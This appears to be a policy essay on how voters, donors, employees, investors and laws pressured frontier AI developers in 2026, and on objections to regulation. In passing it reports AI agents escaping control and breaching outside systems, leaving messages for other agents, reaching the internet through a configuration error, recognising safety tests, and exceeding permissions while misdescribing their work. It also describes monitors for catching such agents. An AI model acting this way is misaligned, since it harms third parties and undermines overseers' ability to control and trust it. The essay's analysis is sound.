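Voters have already acted on concerns about data centers. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local ballot measures on restricting them. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers gave slightly different counts. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect customers from the cost of powering data centers.

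Restrictions on data centers could still affect the danger indirectly. If they left a developer with less computing power than it had planned, it might train its next model more slowly, which would give everyone more time to prepare. But it might instead protect its biggest training run and cut computing power for safety research. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A voter who helped block a data center would have no say in whether the developer slowed its training or cut its safety research.

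Anger about data centers also helped elect people who want to regulate the models themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, will both join the House. Politicians now talk about extinction in ordinary campaign speeches too. Georgia's Senator Jon Ossoff, who won easily, attacked "tech titans" in his victory speech for building bunkers while warning that their own products could wipe out humanity.

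### Money on both sides

People with a stake in AI tried to influence the same voters. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Since Anthropic is a frontier developer, not all of this pressure came from outside the industry.

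Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without its help, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more persuasive.

The two groups' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the author of the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Legislators elsewhere might have concluded that writing an AI law could end their careers.

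By autumn, that lesson was less clear. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters".

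However, a group that wants to block a law needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. A bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House, and an opponent only has to stop it at one of them. Leading the Future could fail to persuade the public and still block a bill if 41 senators refuse to let it come to a vote.

### Customers

Customers can act without waiting for Congress, but those with the most power over a developer may have little interest in a boycott. In 2025, almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). More than four million people would have to cancel $20 monthly subscriptions to reduce annual revenue by as much as losing those two customers would.

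A large buyer could demand better safety controls and expect the developer to listen. But customers mostly push for measures that protect themselves. Anthropic says it depends on customers including Microsoft and SpaceX. SpaceX owns a rival frontier developer, so if it pressed Anthropic on safety, it would have to answer the same questions about its own models.

### Employees

A developer can't replace its researchers as easily as its subscribers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to share-sale filing figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This average doesn't measure what the company would lose if one person left, but it suggests why managers would listen if a whole team threatened to leave.

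OpenAI's employees showed this kind of influence in 2026. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again. He backed out after the Bores race amid "massive pushback" from employees, NDTV Profit reported. No law required him to listen to them. But the employees changed only a political donation, which is easier to give up than a training run.

In July, employees of several frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signatories at 1,386. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. Signing is much easier than refusing to work, so the petition is better evidence of worry than of willingness to stop work. The signatories addressed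 the government because a company that slowed down alone might hand the lead to a rival.

Employees give up more when they resign in protest. Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in early September, saying he didn't want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), his warning that developers were "gambling with our lives" spread fears of extinction to a much wider public. The State of AI reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company cannot easily dismiss a critic as uninformed when one of its own senior researchers agrees with him.

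Coxon can resign from Anthropic only once, and he is no longer there to object to its next decision. If the most worried people leave each company, the people who stay will on average be less worried. Hubinger kept his job and therefore some influence over what Anthropic does, but he is also helping a company he thinks might contribute to a disaster.

Employees can also tell outsiders what they know, and OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October shows the risk of doing so. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what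 its agents think.

OpenAI's research leaders denied this in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that there was a further breach of trust the researchers' letter didn't mention, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They wouldn't describe that breach, which makes it difficult for anyone else to judge who is right.

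### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a reasonable belief that the company has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a gap in the logs may fall outside it. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem, but not to reports made to outside evaluators, journalists or the public. If Korbak is right that he lost his job because of his conversations with METR, SB 53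 would probably not have protected those conversations. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous practice may be legal.

An employee would also have to recognise a catastrophic risk early. Suppose a researcher sees an agent leave messages for other agents, as OpenAI staff did in May. She may find this worrying but be unable to name a specific and substantial danger until after the agents have escaped.

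Wiener has proposed federal whistleblower protections for AI workers. Wiblin thinks these might win support from large majorities of both parties, though he calls the evidence less clear than for other measures. A better law could make it safer for employees to speak out, but it wouldn't remove their financial reason to stay quiet. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. During that wait, an employee with most of her savings in the company has a financial reason not to want alarming stories about it published.

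### Investors

Investors can refuse to fund a company or ask for a lower price to compensate for risk. American securities law helps them by requiring a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material risks, and by making the company, its directors and its underwriters liable for material misstatements in the registration document. The State of AI argues that talking about extinction used to do Anthropic little harm, since it set the company apart as the careful one. In a share offering, the same words could frighten buyers, and leaving them out could lead to a lawsuit.

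Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing to risk factors. It warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that AI research done by its own models might outpace its ability to check new models. In an earlier draft, which Reuters reviewed, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise a safety test, which limits what the test can show. The draft didn't include Anthropic's spending on safety, a figure investors would need to compare the company's warnings with its budget.

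thezvi, who read the public filing closely, thought Anthropic played down the danger in order to sound like a normal company. By his account, it told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. If so, the filing presents one of the developments that most alarms safety researchers as something the business needs.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares, below the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Fear of catastrophe might explain some of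 the difference, but so might turmoil at Nvidia and talk of an AI bubble.

The buyers' calm makes financial sense. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to prefer another company's shares. thezvi jokes that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if it killed everyone. Investors have more reason to worry about smaller failures that would hurt one developer and spare the rest. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for AI companies' ability to keep growing. Like customers' interests, investors' interests overlap with the public's mainly when a failure is visible and bad for business.

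Shareholders who worry about extinction can't do much with their votes. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the voting power, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. This also shields Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to cut safety spending and release models faster. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which leaves the outcome mostly up to the people who build the models.

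Anthropic's legal form adds a weaker constraint. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its certificate of incorporation gives that purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted this purpose. In a listed company, shareholders can sue over the balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At a share price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, a small holding for a pension fund. People who own no shares can't sue over the balance, even though a catastrophe could kill them too.

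OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. When it restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027. Until it files publicly, it can raise money from private investors who may ask hard questions about catastrophic risk without making the answers public. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to update its risk disclosures every year.

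### When attention moves on

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, discovers how much a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. Public concern about AI could follow the same path. If 2027 passes without another shocking incident, voters may turn their attention back to grocery prices and stop asking senators about their promises to regulate AI.

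Supporters of public pressure can reply that the effects of elections and statutes outlast news coverage. Senators who won in November will serve until January 2033, and SB 53 will bind developers until California changes it. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents as they happen and help Congress respond, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus can keep working on a bill after media attention fades.

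But once the public stops paying attention, only the laws legislators have already written will remain. One of November's ballot measures was a 180-day moratorium on data centers in Maine, which could expire before the new Congress passes anything. A permanent law on electricity bills would outlast the moratorium, and might let legislators tell voters that they had dealt with AI.

Wiblin thinks overcoming Trump's opposition will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation. He expects that people would then be perhaps 10 or 100 times more willing to act, but that the debate would be angrier, involve politicians who know less about the subject, and probably center on a slogan such as "ban superintelligence". He therefore wants people to draft careful legislation now, while there is time to get it right. House Democrats may not have settled who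 would handle such legislation. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. But Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

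## The case against outside pressure

A frightened public could push Congress into passing a law that makes things worse. Opponents of new rules argue that China won't follow them, that the biggest developers will shape them to their own advantage, that extinction is the wrong danger to worry about, and that each state will write its own version. People who make one of these objections often reject the others, and some of them want more regulation of AI.

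### China

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans could find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, raised the same worry about state laws, warning that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

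The case against outside pressure is partly about safety. An American law can't bind a Chinese developer, so a strict law might allow a company that American officials can't inspect to take the lead. If that company were also less careful, the law would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

How much a rule helps a rival depends on whether the delays it causes add up. Suppose American and Chinese developers each produce a new generation of models every four months, and the Americans are two generations ahead.

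| American rule | Time between American generations | When China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| A one-month review while work on the next model continues | 4 months | Never, though each American release comes a month later |
| A one-month review before work on the next model can start | 5 months | After 40 months |
| A three-month wait before a model can help train its successor | 7 months | After about 19 months |

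The objection therefore applies strongly to rules that limit the pace of development, such as the wait Amodei proposed in November, but only weakly to most disclosure and auditing. The example also assumes that China never slows down and can't copy American models. A rule that made developers protect their model weights could lengthen the American lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once.

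The Chinese government also delays its own developers when it sees a reason to. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security review before offering many chatbots to the public. The review is largely about political content, so it isn't evidence that Chinese officials share American worries about loss of control.

The United States can protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, without leaving its own developers unsupervised. The administration has been inconsistent about these restrictions. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by the following May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese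 companies dependent on American technology. Even so, officials who approved these sales will struggle to argue that American developers can't take a month for a safety test.

Officials have also imposed delays themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that around the time export controls halted two Anthropic models in June, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

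Another reply is that an escaped agent can do damage in any country. OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts on a German wiki, and California alleges that they attacked foreign governments' health databases. China and the United States therefore each have reason to fear an AI accident in the other. In September 2026, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments, Axios reported.

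The channel will work only if each government knows what its own companies' models have done, and no American law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Cooperation with China therefore gives the United States another reason to require incident reports from its own companies. But sharing information about accidents is much easier than agreeing to slow down, and a country that slows down alone still risks losing its lead.

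### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carriers. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to do something similar. Because audits burden startups more, the two companies, which have never made an annual profit, could use regulation to hold off cheaper competitors. The column describes Meta as especially exposed because it offers open models that anyone can download.

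David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a related accusation after Amodei proposed that developers slow down together. Sacks called the idea a cartel. He also described METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator to work inside developers, as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of Anthropic's early backers, have also funded AI safety groups. On this view, people with a stake in Anthropic fund the campaign for regulation, and groups they support would then supply the experts and evaluators.

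Suspicion of an agreement among developers to slow down is reasonable, even if their intentions are good. In Gan's model of the race, the slower pace that cuts the risk of catastrophe also maximises the developers' joint payoff. Such an agreement could therefore be both a sincere safety measure and a profitable cartel, which is a good reason for officials to set the terms in public.

But the column gets the thresholds backwards when it warns that Anthropic would clear them and startups would not. In the current laws and bills, a threshold's duties apply only to companies that cross it, so the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and FRONTIER spare most startups the heaviest duties.

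A more careful version of the objection concerns companies as they grow. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter post, accepts that FRONTIER wouldn't force a "garage lab" to apply to a federal board. But it warns of a shortage of verifiers, comparing it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, check the market for such shortages every year. A shortage would also affect the largest developers first, so it would be a poor way to protect them.

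Exempting small firms solves only part of the problem, since a captured regulator can also be lenient with large ones. So far this has been the more visible danger. Industry lobbying weakened both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would give officials less power than FRONTIER would. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concluded that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted.

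Outside testing can fail in the same way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Miranda Bogen and her co-authors also describe eight conditions for effective assessment, so they evidently think better design can help.

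The design of a regulator's board matters too. The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this kind of funding to the way companies paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address the problem by having more public governors than industry ones, but that may not be enough, because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. If Sacks is right about METR, for example, Anthropic's evaluator should be chosen by someone other than Anthropic who doesn't depend on the same donors.

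### Present harms

Some critics think the campaign for oversight focuses on the wrong danger. In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from orbital physics. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for extinction by AI, so a figure such as 10% is a guess, even when it comes from an expert.

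Others object that focusing on hypothetical dangers distracts from harm that AI companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Trump goes much further and dismisses the danger as a hoax.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument most weakens the case for policies that need an estimate of the probability of extinction, such as punitive damages and insurance premiums. Other policies need much less information. For example, an official doesn't have to know the chance of extinction to forbid a model from switching off its monitoring software. Loss of control over AI agents has also already happened, in the Hugging Face breach, although the step from that breach to extinction is still hypothetical.

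In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them.

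People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. If talk of catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, their worry about those harms should have fallen.

The experiments are good evidence about how people react to a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, and they didn't measure how legislators spend their time, which is more limited than people's capacity for worry. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had passed the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A long fight over extinction could easily delay a bill about something else. But in 2025 California passed both SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots that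 was partly meant to protect children.

The critics have a stronger argument about what the rules leave out. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of people will never meet a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology paper raises this concern about industry proposals, which mostly target catastrophic risk. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, Bogen said her organisation had concentrated on people's experiences with AI today, not on self-improving systems. But she saw a common cause in companies making decisions too quickly to consider the risks.

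Ramzanali and Lenhart similarly think laws for a few frontier developers may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete". They consider the proposed oversight too narrow and want a new expert agency that would also promote competition and protect personal data.

### Fifty sets of rules

Companies that sell the same model everywhere would like to follow one set of rules. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions and doesn't compare what the laws cost with the harm they might prevent.

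A better argument, which doesn't depend on that estimate, is that one large state can effectively set policy for the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California. People in Ohio can't vote in California's elections, whereas Congress represents both states.

Preemption means that a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts the draft bill of June 2026 as the third attempt at preemption in Congress.

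| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption through the annual defence bill | It failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | States objected, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue |
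| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not passed one by December |
| June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Representative Trahan's November revision would keep more protective state laws |

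In return for the freeze, the June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and exposed them to penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is stricter than SB 53, but the audits would have expired after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

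The administration has also opposed state rules when it had no national law to put in their place. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable". The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, much like California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent before it died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

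By December, preemption had lost support. Trahan released her revision 16 days after Democrats won control of Congress, and the SAFE and MONITOR proposals would also let stronger state laws survive. Lawyers call this a federal floor, because states can add to the national rule but can't go below it. Cimino defended narrow preemption where the federal standard is very strong, but promised to revise Anthropic's draft to preserve more of the states' role.

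A floor doesn't give companies the single rulebook they want. But the practical difference may be small for frontier developers, since only California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws, and California's and New York's closely match. A developer facing different reporting deadlines can meet the shortest. It would have a serious problem if one state required it to publish something that another told it to keep secret.

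Preemption may also be necessary to pass a law. Cimino says some members of Congress are very reluctant to vote for an AI bill that doesn't limit regulation at some level. Supporters of oversight might sensibly give up some state powers in exchange for a strong federal regulator, but they would be giving up a lot if that regulator were weak.

### What would defeat oversight altogether

Someone who objects to fifty different sets of state rules is arguing for a different rulemaker, such as the national government. To argue against oversight itself, they would have to show that no national law could do more good than harm, and the number of state laws has little bearing on that.

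Critics who call extinction speculative would have to show that the risk is too small to justify even modest precautions, and that no lesser harm justifies them either. Uncertainty about the risk doesn't show this, because the risk might also be larger than expected. Critics who care most about present harms mostly want more scrutiny of developers.

The risk of regulatory capture would defeat the case for oversight if every arrangement legislators could realistically adopt left the public worse off than having no oversight. The airline example supports abolishing a particular kind of economic regulator, but it doesn't show that safety inspections are useless. Townhall itself complains that Amodei's essay omitted product liability, which is also a form of outside pressure.

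The China objection comes closest to ruling out oversight altogether, because the danger could rise even if American officials wrote a good rule and enforced it honestly. Its supporters would still have to show that reading a developer's incident reports or testing its models significantly shrinks the United States' lead, and that this loss is more dangerous than leaving American developers unwatched. The case against a long pause that only one country observes is much easier to make.

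## What has moved developers so far

If developers act on catastrophic risk without being forced to, many of the proposed laws would add little. Their record is now long enough to check whether they do. Governments have collected safety promises from AI companies since 2023, and researchers have scored the results. In the second half of 2026, some developers also paused training or held back models without an order from a court or regulator.

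### Promises to governments

The companies that signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments made eight promises, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

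The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

Companies did best at things they had other reasons to do. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a program to detect insider threats, and 11 companies gave no evidence of any of the three measures for protecting weights. The average for protecting weights was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the individual scores it describes.)

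A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. A high score can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them produced neither. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a promise changed a company's behavior, because the study can't show what the company would have done without the promise.

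After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Even in a young industry, a company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. On loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider couldn't tell when they would have to pause. These scores measure what companies promised, so a company with a vague framework might still behave well.

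### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic based its argument on what would happen if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on. This argument gets some support from Gan's model, in which a lab that slows down alone gets its rivals to slow down only partly. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, since that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

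OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the index twice a year. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies.

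| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

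The grades are the reviewers' opinions, and several reviewers are well known for worrying about advanced AI. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, which may have hurt their grades. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls. It is easier to check that four companies weakened their promises than to agree on a plan's grade.

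The reviewers' evidence ended on June 3, five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the index helps show where developers were heading before the breach. They were publishing fuller safety frameworks, partly because American and European legal deadlines were approaching, but they were also weakening the promises that would have been most burdensome to keep.

### What changed after July

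After the breach, OpenAI slowed down more than anyone would have expected from its written promises. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed each kind of work as it became safe enough.

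OpenAI also changed how it responds to security alarms. Automated detectors now monitor the models and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, by contrast, the on-call staff let the hacking test continue after a security tool flagged its agents.

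The changes were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said that investigating the breach probably took another $4 million to $15 million of computing power. The higher figure is only 0.3% of the $5 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024, so the permanent monitoring and the delays probably cost far more than the investigation.

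| Date in 2026 | Change | What came just before | Stated reason | Cost | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To July 9 | OpenAI limits a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" | A request from the American government | Officials wanted to assess the model | A later public release | The limit ended on July 9 |
| After July 20 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The breach | The breach, and signs that its Astra model could be dangerous at hacking | Research delays and more monitoring | Training resumed with stricter controls |
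| August 7 | OpenAI slows Astra's development and release | Internal tests of Astra | Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking | Several weeks' delay | OpenAI released Astra in September, with limits on its hacking abilities |
| To August 28 | OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The breach and the Astra tests | Training environments had to become safer | Weeks of delay | The run restarted under new rules |
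| By August 31 | Anthropic halts outside hacking evaluations and pauses riskier training environments | Its own models had reached outside systems during tests | To improve alignment and security | Some training stopped for several weeks | The training pause was temporary |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Coxon's resignation and further incidents | AI was starting to speed up its own development | Little until companies act on it | Anthropic admitted evaluators in October and kept releasing models |
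| September 15 | OpenAI backs parts of the FRONTIER Act | Amodei's essay and growing public alarm | The largest developers should face outside audits | None until it becomes law | Congress hadn't passed it by December |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Its research systems needed better security | 11 days of training | Training resumed without live internet access |
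| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | The model didn't stay within its permissions or describe its work well enough | Nearly two months until the next version | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

Anthropic's pause is hard to reconcile with what it had told reporters. In mid-August, it said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days after that report, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted evaluations and paused training itself, in a post called "Improving our alignment and security efforts".

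In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, coordinate how fast they advance, and cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The other two proposals depended on rivals or governments, so Anthropic could sincerely want a slower race and still decline to slow down alone.

### What each episode can show

The timing of a developer's decision can be a poor guide to what caused it. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators on November 16, the same day California sued it. The state's investigation may have hurried OpenAI along, but the lawsuit came too late to have started the process, because four such agreements take more than a day to negotiate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats the agreements as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI's own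 reference to the White House Accord was milder than that.

Talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body also became public during September's alarm over AI. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the talks had started earlier, in response to a July essay by Demis Hassabis.

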